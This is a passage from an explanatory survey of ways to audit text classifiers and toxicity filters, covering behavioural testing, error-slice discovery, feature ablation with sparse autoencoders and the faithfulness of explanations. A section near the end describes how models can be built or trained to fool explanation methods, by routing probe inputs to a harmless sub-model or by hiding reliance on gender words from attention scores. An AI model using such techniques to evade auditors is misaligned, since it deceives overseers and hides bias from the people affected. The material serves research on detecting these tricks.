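The original texts rarely contain every useful combination of concepts, so the model writes new texts. If a patient reports a strong headache that gets worse in the light, the model might remove the sensitivity to light and keep the headache. It then rechecks the concepts in the edited text. The method accepts the edit only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. Otherwise the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. Each accepted edit becomes the starting point for the next. After 11 rounds of edits for each original text, a standard algorithm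 uses the results to work out which arrows belong in the graph.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to three language models and three tasks: diagnosing diseases, judging film reviews and choosing the better of two answers to a question. The models used similar concepts to diagnose diseases from artificial texts, but different concepts to judge film reviews, so two models that give a review the same label may do so for different reasons.

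Nobody knows the correct graph for a language model, so the researchers could test the graphs only indirectly. They checked whether the concepts with arrows to the label predicted it better than other sets of concepts. For film reviews and the model GPT-OSS-20B, these concepts predicted the label with 84% accuracy, compared with an average of 78% for the other sets. That average is easy to beat because many of the other sets contain few useful concepts. In a stricter comparison, the graph's set ranked among the top three in 50% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and task, compared with about 12% by chance.

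The researchers ran the same tests on the arrows between concepts and got similar results. But these tests cover only direct causes, so they don't confirm longer chains. The same language model proposes the concepts, writes the edits and judges whether they worked, so its mistakes can carry over into the graph. If the model treats every use of a slur as abusive, for example, it is unlikely to propose reclaimed use as a concept, and the graph will probably omit it.

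## The case for examining the whole model instead of single decisions

One explanation can't show whether an error belongs to a pattern, so some researchers conclude that people looking for faults shouldn't start from single decisions. People also generalise badly from single explanations, as the graduate students did with Polyjuice's surprising edits.

Correcting individual predictions has a similar limit. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni point out in *FIND* (2020) that it corrects only the errors in the examples at hand, so any fault those examples don't trigger stays hidden in the model.

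Researchers who take this view either test the classifier on large numbers of texts, many of them written for the purpose, or look inside the model to see what it has learned.

### Testing one ability at a time

Software engineers often test a program by checking its outputs for chosen inputs, without reading its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this practice to language models. Their method, CheckList, gives the inspector a table to fill in. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, coping with typing errors, recognising names, understanding the order of events or treating groups fairly. Each column is a type of test:

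- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious label. A toxicity filter should rate "I am a gay man" as harmless.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding an insult to a comment shouldn't lower its toxicity score.

Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled texts, because they compare the classifier's outputs with each other. The other type does, but templates save most of the writing. The software can fill in the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Five negations, six verbs and ten things would give 300 sentences. A language model suggests words for the gaps, and the inspector picks the suitable ones.

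Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The table shows each service's failure rate on four of the tests in November 2019.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a negative sentence, which shouldn't make the text more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
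| Simple negation ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

The figures are too old to describe today's services, but they show that ordinary accuracy measurements can miss bugs. A BERT classifier in the same study was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation but failed on 84.8% of the sentences with a negation at the end. An inspector who explained its benchmark predictions one at a time would have seen mostly correct answers.

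The researchers then invited the team responsible for Microsoft's service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model on public and internal benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs that customers had reported. Its members thought of roughly 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some covered things the researchers hadn't thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version. This is good evidence that CheckList can help people who know their model well, although Ribeiro and colleagues helped to write the tests and don't say how many bugs the team found.

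In a controlled study, eighteen people with experience in language technology spent two hours, including instructions, testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average. Six others received short descriptions of the capabilities and found 5.5. The remaining six also had the template software and found 6.2.

Most of the improvement came with a list of things to test. People with the list covered 7.5 capabilities on average, compared with 3.2 for those without it. Templates increased the size of each test from five sentences to about 198. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new rater gave nearly identical results overall.

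### Letting a language model propose the tests

CheckList finds only the failures that somebody thinks to test for. The three commercial services passed its simple fairness tests, correctly labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that passing didn't make the services fair. Two years later, *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) started from tests like these and quickly found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

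They found it with AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person guides it. The inspector starts with a few tests on a topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt, and the language model, GPT-3 in these experiments, typically writes 25 to 150 more. AdaTest runs the new tests through the classifier and lists the most likely failures first. The inspector reads only those, rejects any whose expected answer is wrong, and adds the good ones to the topic. AdaTest uses these additions in later prompts, so the language model proposes more sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

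One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly gave no chance of being positive. It gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" a 0.28 chance and, a few suggestions later, gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a 0.94 chance. Few people would have guessed that the classifier would get the sentence about eggs wrong after getting the one about pizza right.

In one study, ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Ribeiro and Lundberg also asked 24 people without a technical background, half progressives and half conservatives, to find political statements that they would consider appropriate to post but that Perspective rated as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a page that showed Perspective's prediction while they typed. Everyone used AdaTest second, but the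 researchers estimate that practice could explain at most a 2.5-fold increase.

Participants also had to write statements on behalf of the other political side. Independent raters from that side accepted these only half as often as statements by its own members. Even with a language model's help, an inspector who doesn't belong to a group can therefore collect many apparent failures that the group wouldn't recognise as failures.

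AdaTest also helps check repairs. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment model to treat neutral statements about immigration as neutral, it began to label strong opinions such as "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral too. Another round of testing exposed this new shortcut, and more training removed it. For the duplicate-question model, repeated rounds of AdaTest on six faulty topics repaired 11 topics in a CheckList test set and damaged none, while training on thousands of labelled Polyjuice edits repaired two and damaged one.

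A software company's team got similar results with a classifier that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write extra training examples. Two members found many new bugs with AdaTest in an hour, and one then spent about three hours fixing bugs. On two new collections of texts, the classifier's F1 score rose from about 0.66 to about 0.77. Since AdaTest also uses GPT-3, the improvement must be due to how the team used the language model.

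Later work suggests that even a thorough search misses many bugs. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a model that experts had debugged with AdaTest until they could hardly find more failures. A new tool, CoDev, quickly revealed about five more kinds of bug for each of the six concepts they had supposedly fixed. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes another successor, AdaTest++, which has a separate panel for suggesting topics. In its example audit, a sentiment classifier failed four of six tests about sanitation workers, a group that few inspectors would list among identity terms.

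### Searching for groups with many errors

If an inspector has plenty of labelled texts, a program can look for groups on which the classifier does badly. *Domino* (2022) gives a formal definition of such a group, or slice:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(x),y)\mid S=1\bigr]<\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(x),y)\mid S=0\bigr]-\epsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the prediction, $y$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy. $S$ is 1 for texts in the group and 0 for all others. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a filter is 90% accurate on most comments but 75% accurate on comments about religion, the comments about religion are a high-error group. The members must also share something that a person would recognise, since otherwise anyone could make a useless group with 0% accuracy by collecting all the errors.

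Programs usually find groups of similar examples with similar errors by turning each example into a list of numbers and clustering the lists. An inspector then describes what the examples in a cluster have in common. This seems well suited to discovering bias, because nobody has to name the affected group in advance.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people describe the groups correctly, using a model that detects objects such as trains and broccoli in photos. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of 20 photos and described in writing where they thought the model did badly. The sets came from two search programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, or were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then collected other photos that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on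 these photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

Participants' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino was clearly better than random errors. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos on the screen were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of these groups, the three students who saw the same photos gave three different descriptions.

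Johnson and colleagues think the programs mislead people because the programs search for errors. A program might group 20 wrongly flagged comments about football and leave out hundreds of football comments that the filter classified correctly. The inspector would conclude that the filter does badly on comments about football. The experiment used photographs and would need repeating with text, but the problem isn't specific to photographs.

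An inspector can avoid the mistake by testing the description on new examples. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that takes a written description and tries to find every matching example, including those the model got right. The inspector can then use this complete group to test the hypothesis drawn from the high-error group.

Such searches can also use an annotator's time efficiently. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in toxicity classification. Their program selects errors that probably belong together, and a person confirms whether they do. For several groups, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available information about group membership. People had defined these groups beforehand, so the result shows that the program can recover known groups with less labelling, but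 not that it can find unsuspected ones.

### Separating patterns in the data from faults in the model

A suspicious pattern in the training data is a bug only if the classifier uses it. *UNMASK*, the tool in which a language model proposes such patterns, checks this in stages. It first tests whether a pattern is associated with a particular label, and repeats the test on texts it had set aside. It then looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, because a classifier that relies on the pattern will mislabel them unusually often. Finally, it edits the pattern out of real texts to see how the prediction changes.

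BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK confirmed that BERT used nine of ten suspicious patterns, while RoBERTa used only six. RoBERTa ignored patterns associated with contradiction that influenced BERT. Someone who inspected only the data would have reported the same faults for both models.

UNMASK found no shortcuts in use by sentiment classifiers, but it may have missed some because it tests only the patterns that its language model proposes. The MiCE experiments had shown that another film review classifier relied on ratings such as "7/10".

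UNMASK can also use confirmed patterns to repair the model. It builds a balanced set of examples with and without each pattern, and retrains only the model's final layer. On a large collection of online comments, this raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and identity group to 70.1%. An earlier version of the method reached the same accuracy but needed comments that people had labelled by identity group.

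### Switching off what the model has learned

All these methods infer a fault from the classifier's outputs. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni developed FIND at Imperial College London, a framework that shows people what the model has learned and lets them remove parts of it. The researchers tested FIND on convolutional neural networks, a simpler type of classifier than BERT. Each network turned a text into 30 numbers, or features, and each feature responded to certain phrases of two, three or four words.

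FIND makes a word cloud for each feature from the training texts. The phrases that activate the feature most strongly appear in the largest type. One cloud might contain "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten online workers look at each cloud and say which label it suits, if any. If the majority disagrees with the way the model uses the feature, FIND switches it off:

$$p=\text{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f+b\bigr)$$

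The list $f$ holds the 30 features, and $W$ holds the weight of each feature for each label. $Q$ starts as a table of ones. Changing a feature's column in $Q$ to zeros cancels its weights, so the feature no longer affects the prediction. The constants $b$ adjust the result, and softmax turns it into probabilities. FIND then retrains the final layer on the original data, with the unwanted features still disabled.

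The first experiment checked whether people could judge features from word clouds. Workers rated the features of restaurant review classifiers trained on only 500 examples. Switching off the ten best-rated features damaged the classifiers most, while switching off the ten worst-rated ones slightly improved them. In a similar test with product categories, even the worst-rated features were slightly useful.

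FIND worked well on the newsgroup task from the LIME experiments. Several word clouds for atheism were mostly names such as Keith and Gregg. About 14 of the 30 features were switched off based on workers' answers. The average F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about Christianity and atheism. Improvements were smaller for a clothing-review classifier, whose shortcuts were less obvious. One of its features responded to "my 3 year old", a phrase common in positive reviews.

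Bias was harder to remove. In a classifier that separated surgeons' biographies from nurses', the workers' choices reduced the differences between men and women in false positives (from 0.250 to 0.163) and false negatives (from 0.338 to 0.149), which are measures closely related to group disparity. But in a classifier of abusive language, the same procedure made gender bias worse. Many features responded to abusive phrases that mentioned women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers reasonably judged these features relevant to abuse.

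Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one person to switch off every feature with gender words in it, even if it also detected abuse. Removing these 18 of the 30 features reduced most of the bias measures, but F1 fell by 4% on the original collection and by 1% on another. When a single feature detects both mentions of women and abuse, switching it off removes both. The newsgroup fault was easier to repair because many of the names had features of their own.

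The method also becomes laborious for larger models. BERT has 768 features before its final layer, and each can respond to several unrelated patterns. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested combining FIND with a technique that separates those patterns.

### Splitting mixed features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is one such technique. It is a small neural network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) write the result as

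$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the model's list of numbers for one token. Each $v_i$ is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that pattern is present. The constant $b$ is the same for every token, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ the autoencoder fails to reproduce. During training, the autoencoder must reconstruct $x$ as accurately as possible while using few patterns at a time. This encourages each pattern to stand for one recognisable thing, such as sports statistics or words about women. Nobody has to label these things in advance, but someone has to work out afterwards what each pattern means.

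Marks and colleagues used these patterns, which they also call features, to repair a classifier that confused profession with gender. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and no one could tell from the training data, or from a test set from the same source, which of the two the classifier had learned.

Their method, SHIFT, first finds the features that matter most to the classifier. The effect of a feature $a$ on one text is

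$$\text{effect}(a)=m(x\mid a=0)-m(x)$$

where $m$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so higher values are worse. If setting a feature to zero lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, $m$ rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of 0.4. Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so SHIFT estimates the effects with integrated gradients.

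This produced 67 features. The researchers inspected each one by reading passages that strongly activated it, drawn from a general collection of text. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. The table shows the results on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

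| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A 50% match with gender means the predictions are unrelated to it. With retraining, SHIFT therefore came close to matching a classifier also trained on female professors and male nurses, without using labelled examples of either. Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure on the model's original numbers, but gave up because essentially none of them had a recognisable meaning.

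This is the strongest result for examining a model's internals. However, the researchers had planted the fault and judged the features themselves, so they knew that gender was the problem. The fault also affected the entire training set, and the underlying language model, Pythia-70M, was tiny. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a version of SHIFT in which a program, rather than a person, chooses the features. But the program finds them using a second classifier trained to predict the unwanted signal, so someone must already know what the signal is.

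### From features to faults

Newer work has tried to make such features useful to inspectors who don't know what is wrong. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool for this called SAEfarer, described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They demonstrated it on a BERT classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their autoencoder turns the 768 numbers for each token into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once.

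There are too many features to read through (6,144), so SAEfarer ranks them by their connection with errors. To find out why the classifier labels some technology articles as business, an inspector can ask for the features whose articles most often get that wrong label. The tool then shows passages that activate each feature and lets the inspector type in new text to see whether it also activates the feature.

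Five doctoral students who worked on explaining machine learning tried the tool for half an hour each. They found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected to the students' own test sentences. The tool showed only short passages, so the students sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong label. Kerrigan and colleagues asked for the students' opinions but didn't measure whether anyone found a real fault.

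Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measured whether features improve an audit and found little improvement. They trained one model on a collection that included toxic comments and another on a version without them. A language model, standing in for a human judge, saw a model's one to five most important autoencoder features and had to say which kind of training that model had received. An ideal judge would have gained nearly all the possible benefit from three features. The language model became no more accurate with one or two features, and its accuracy rose by only four percentage points with five.

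The features contained the answer, but the judge, Qwen3-14B, mostly failed to extract it. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and people might do better. SHIFT avoided this problem because its researchers knew enough to interpret the features.

### Ideas or access

Behavioural tests need only black-box access, so an outside auditor can run CheckList or AdaTest on a commercial service. But somebody has to think of the right topic to test, such as sanitation workers. Searching for high-error groups requires fewer ideas about what to look for, but it depends on correct labels, so it can miss a dialect bias that the filter shares with its annotators.

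FIND and SHIFT let an auditor look for problems by examining the model's own features, without having to invent a test first. Both require access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial services. SHIFT also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and training one takes a lot of computation. An auditor with an open-weight model such as Llama Guard could both examine features and run tests. If a feature responded to a particular dialect, for example, the auditor could write a few hundred harmless sentences in that dialect and count how many the model flags.

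## Do explanations describe the classifier accurately?

Auditors who suspect that a feature responds to a dialect can test the idea on a few hundred sentences. People who read word scores often accept them without testing, though a plausible score may still be wrong about the classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four scoring methods to one BERT classifier and one sentence about a film, which contains the name "eastwood". The method that measures the overall size of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. LIME and another gradient method gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer couldn't tell from these scores whether the classifier links certain names with good or bad reviews.

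The methods may disagree partly because some ignore the direction of a word's effect. The size of a gradient has no sign, so a name that pushes strongly against the predicted label can rank highest by that method and lowest by one that keeps the sign. But this doesn't explain the middling score from integrated gradients.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that people's judgements about which words ought to matter can't reveal what a model relies on, whereas a shortcut that researchers have planted can. Asking people therefore won't settle which explanation method is right. If a toxicity filter relies on "gay", a faithful explanation should highlight "gay", even though no sensible person would mark it as evidence of abuse.

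### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues started with three collections: single sentences about films (about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (about ten times longer) and comments from Wikipedia, 9% of them toxic. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up words at random positions, and set the labels according to those words alone. Adding these copies made each collection 20% larger. They planted three types of shortcut:

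- **Single token.** One made-up word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two words determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two types imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little alone and the order matters. For these types, the researchers also added single made-up words to some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model had to learn the combination.

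They then checked that the models really used the shortcuts. Models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate on a test set in which every text contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the shortcuts, because average accuracy on the original test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

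The remaining step was to see whether each method ranked the planted words first. If a shortcut has $k$ words, precision is the share of them that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring words, averaged over all the test texts $D$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked words and $G(x)$ is the set of planted words that matter. A method that always finds one word of a pair and misses the other has a precision of 0.5. The other measure, mean rank, is how far down the list one must read on average to find all the planted words. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single word and 2 for a pair.

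The table gives the precision for BERT. Each cell lists the results for a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair.

| Method | Film sentences | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
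| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

The simplest method performed much better than the others, although other researchers had sometimes dismissed it because its scores have no sign. The top two rows differ only in how they combine each token's gradients, and averaging them gives much worse results. Gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the token's embedding values before adding them up, also did badly.

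LIME almost always found a single planted word but had trouble with combinations. For the token-in-context rule in film reviews, it had a respectable precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97. It tended to put one planted word near the top of the list and the other far down, so an inspector would see only half of the rule. Ranking words by the overall size of the gradient gave a mean rank of 2 for the same rule.

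These results don't carry over to other models. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in these models, but the size of the gradient found only about half of the planted words in the combinations. The methods' settings also mattered. LIME improved when it used 1,000 altered copies instead of 100, but using 3,000 added little. The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on what counted as a blank text.

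Claims such as "gradients are faithful" or "LIME is unfaithful" should therefore specify the model and settings. Developers can repeat the test on their own architecture before choosing a method, but outside auditors can't, because it involves training a new model. The test is also easier for the methods than most real biases would be, because the planted words appeared nowhere else, were perfectly reliable and occurred in about a sixth of the training texts. Each result also comes from a single trained model.

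In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tried a subtler shortcut. They edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify them. The names were in just 0.3% of the training reviews, but replacing the original actor's name in positive reviews with the one from negative reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. The reverse swap in negative reviews cut accuracy from 70% to 33%.

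They then compared the scores for the "bad" actor with the scores for random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated them about as well as LIME by one measure and more clearly by another, with one pass through the model instead of LIME's 3,000. Some of the model's later attention heads, the parts that move information from one token to another, attended to the actor's name and pushed the model towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. The new method adds up how much each token contributes through such heads.

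That works when a model forms its prediction at a single word. If the model combines information from the whole sentence, that information may collect at the full stop, which the method would then highlight. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't compare the overall size of the gradient, which won the earlier test, so we don't know whether it would have won this one.

### Masked words and fluent rewrites

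LIME's difficulties may come partly from the texts it uses. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can produce "movie bad", which is unlike the texts the classifier was trained on. LIME fits its formula to the classifier's scores on thousands of such fragments. Replacing words with a mask symbol causes a similar problem, because BERT's original training included its mask symbol but its later training as a classifier did not.

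The way a method removes words can change its explanation. With the same classifier and film sentences, LIME's precision for the token-in-context shortcut in the planted-shortcut test was 0.88 when it replaced words with BERT's symbol for unknown words, 0.62 when it used the mask symbol, and 0.63 when it deleted them.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with real words instead. The method selects which words of a text to keep exactly as they are and has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments) rewrite the rest. For the neighbour comment, it might keep "My", "neighbour" and "music" and get "My new neighbour teaches music". It makes 20 such versions, half meant to preserve the classifier's label and half meant to change it. It then runs the classifier on all the versions and fits a linear formula, as LIME does.

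An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase the text freely. This also produces fluent sentences, but if the vocabulary, grammar and tone change together, the formula can't separate their effects. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech examples, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases, which is a problem when inspecting toxicity filters.

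Mihaila and colleagues compared the methods on 150 texts, 50 from each of three collections. The scores measure how well each method ranked the words that people marked as evidence above the other words. A random ranking would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Method | Film sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
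| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first in every column, though integrated gradients did better on film sentiment and hate speech by a second measure, which gives higher scores for picking out a few exact words. The bigger problem is that the test measures how well explanations agree with people's judgments, not how accurately they describe the classifier, and it includes only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. A method that correctly showed that a filter relied on the word "gay" would score lower if the annotators had marked something else. LIME's results on hate speech and grammar are also so far below chance that noise alone can't explain them, and the test can't show the cause.

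There is good reason to expect explanations based on fluent rewrites to be more faithful, but there is no direct evidence yet. A planted-shortcut test would provide that evidence. The language model's own associations between words and labels also affect the rewrites that the formula learns from. The method is still practical for outside auditors because it needs only 20 queries to the classifier instead of thousands.

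### Explanations that a provider can rig

Another weakness of masked text is that a program can learn to recognise it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) exploits this to hide a model's bias. Its models have a biased part, a harmless part and a detector that chooses between them. The detector sends real inputs to the biased part and the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate to the harmless part. The explanations therefore describe the harmless part, which makes no decisions about real inputs.

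They used data in tables, but the idea is easy to apply to text. A filter could hide the neighbour comment because of the word "gay" but send any text with missing words to a second filter, which looks only for insults. Nearly all of LIME's copies of the comment would then get low scores with or without "gay", so LIME would give the word an importance close to zero. Replacing "gay" with "straight" would still reveal the bias, because the new comment is an ordinary sentence and would go to the biased filter, which would score it differently. Fluent rewrites like LIME-LLM's should also be harder to detect than masked text, though Mihaila and colleagues didn't test this.

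A developer can also train a model to produce misleading explanations. Pruthi and colleagues did so in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020). Attention weights show how much a model draws on each token at a given step, and some tools display them as if they were importance scores. The researchers added a training penalty that grew with the attention on a list of forbidden words, such as words revealing gender. The models learned to put very little attention on those words but kept using them. A model can do this by copying the information from a forbidden word into the numbers for its neighbours. People who saw the resulting explanations were misled into thinking that a biased model did not use gender.

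The same thing could happen without any dishonesty. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues proposed a similar procedure for reducing bias, which penalises high importance scores for identity terms. When Wang and colleagues later tested such penalties, they measured bias separately, so they could tell whether it had fallen. A developer who checked only that the scores had fallen couldn't tell whether the classifier had been repaired or had just learned to keep its scores low.

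### What a checked edit implies

Counterfactuals avoid many of these problems because the classifier makes both decisions, before and after the edit. But what a changed decision implies about the classifier's reasons depends on who or what wrote the edit.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods of editing a text to change a BERT classifier's output. HotFlip, which comes from research on attacking classifiers, uses gradients to find the replacement words that change the output most, whether or not they make sense. CLOSS searches in a similar way but considers only words that are plausible in that position according to a language model. Polyjuice generates varied edits without using the classifier. The two versions of FIZLE prompt a language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, for a counterfactual, and the guided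 version has it list the important words first.

The researchers used 1,000 sentences about films and 1,000 question-sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier had to decide whether the sentence answered the question. Similarity is 1 if the text is unchanged, and perplexity is lower for more natural text.

| Method | Films: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity | Questions: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
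|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

The language models wrote more natural text, and the methods with access to gradients flipped the label more reliably, at least when we compare CLOSS with the rest. GPT-4 Turbo did well on film reviews, where the words that express an opinion are obvious. It did poorly on the questions, where someone who can't see inside the classifier has to guess what it depends on.

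Failed edits are not a serious problem in themselves, because an inspector can run the classifier and discard them. It matters more which successful edits a method finds. A language model asked to make a negative review positive will change "dull" to "gripping". This flips the label, but it only shows the inspector that the classifier responds to words anyone would expect it to respond to. The language model is unlikely to try removing "Posting" from a message about atheism. HotFlip might well try that, but the inspector would have to find the edit among many nonsensical ones. McAleese and Keane didn't test whether any of the five methods exposes faults.

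### The effect of changing a concept

People inspecting a classifier often want to know how much a concept such as gender affects its decisions across more than one pair of texts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect can be measured correctly with edits by language models. To know the correct answer, they generated the texts from rules they had written.

One of their three collections consists of personal statements by job applicants. The rules specify how concepts influence each other, with some random variation. Gender, for instance, affects an applicant's quality rating only through things like education and work experience. GPT-4o turns each set of values into a statement, following a template and a short invented biography. To produce the counterfactual for a female applicant, the program changes the gender, keeps all the random factors the same,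 works out what else would change under the rules, and has GPT-4o write the statement again from the same template and biography. If $x$ is the original statement and $x'$ the new one, the effect on a classifier $f$ is

$$\text{effect}=f(x')-f(x)$$

Toker and colleagues compared these effects with the estimates from several explanation methods, for five classifiers. One measure was how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect. The method that used a language model to edit the text was right 49% of the time, which is about chance. The best method was right 74% of the time. It searches a collection of existing texts for the most similar one in which the concept has the desired value, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two texts. It measures similarity using a model trained on the same task.

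Language models had beaten this kind of matching in an older test on restaurant reviews. But people wrote that test's reference edits, and both people and language models tend to change as few words as possible, so Toker and colleagues argue that the test rewarded imitation of human editing. In their own test, the prompt allowed the language model to change whatever depended on the target concept but didn't specify how. Changing only "he" to "she" ignores how the applicant's education or career would have differed under the test's rules.

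The new test somewhat favours matching, because the texts it searches come from the same rules as the right answers. The texts are also artificial. A minimal edit can still be the right tool. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier treats two equally qualified applicants differently because of gender should keep the qualifications fixed and change only the gender. But it would be a mistake to present the result as the whole effect of being a woman on the classifier's decisions.

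The three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of the applicants were work experience, education and race. Even the best method left race out of its top three, though an auditor would want to know that race mattered. Matching listed age instead, and the language model's edits listed socioeconomic status.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

A platform that prompts a language model to moderate comments can also ask the model what would have changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers in ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model first labelled a text. It was then told to edit the text as little as possible so that the label would change, and finally it labelled the edited text without being told where it came from. The two tasks were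 judging film reviews and deciding whether one statement follows from another.

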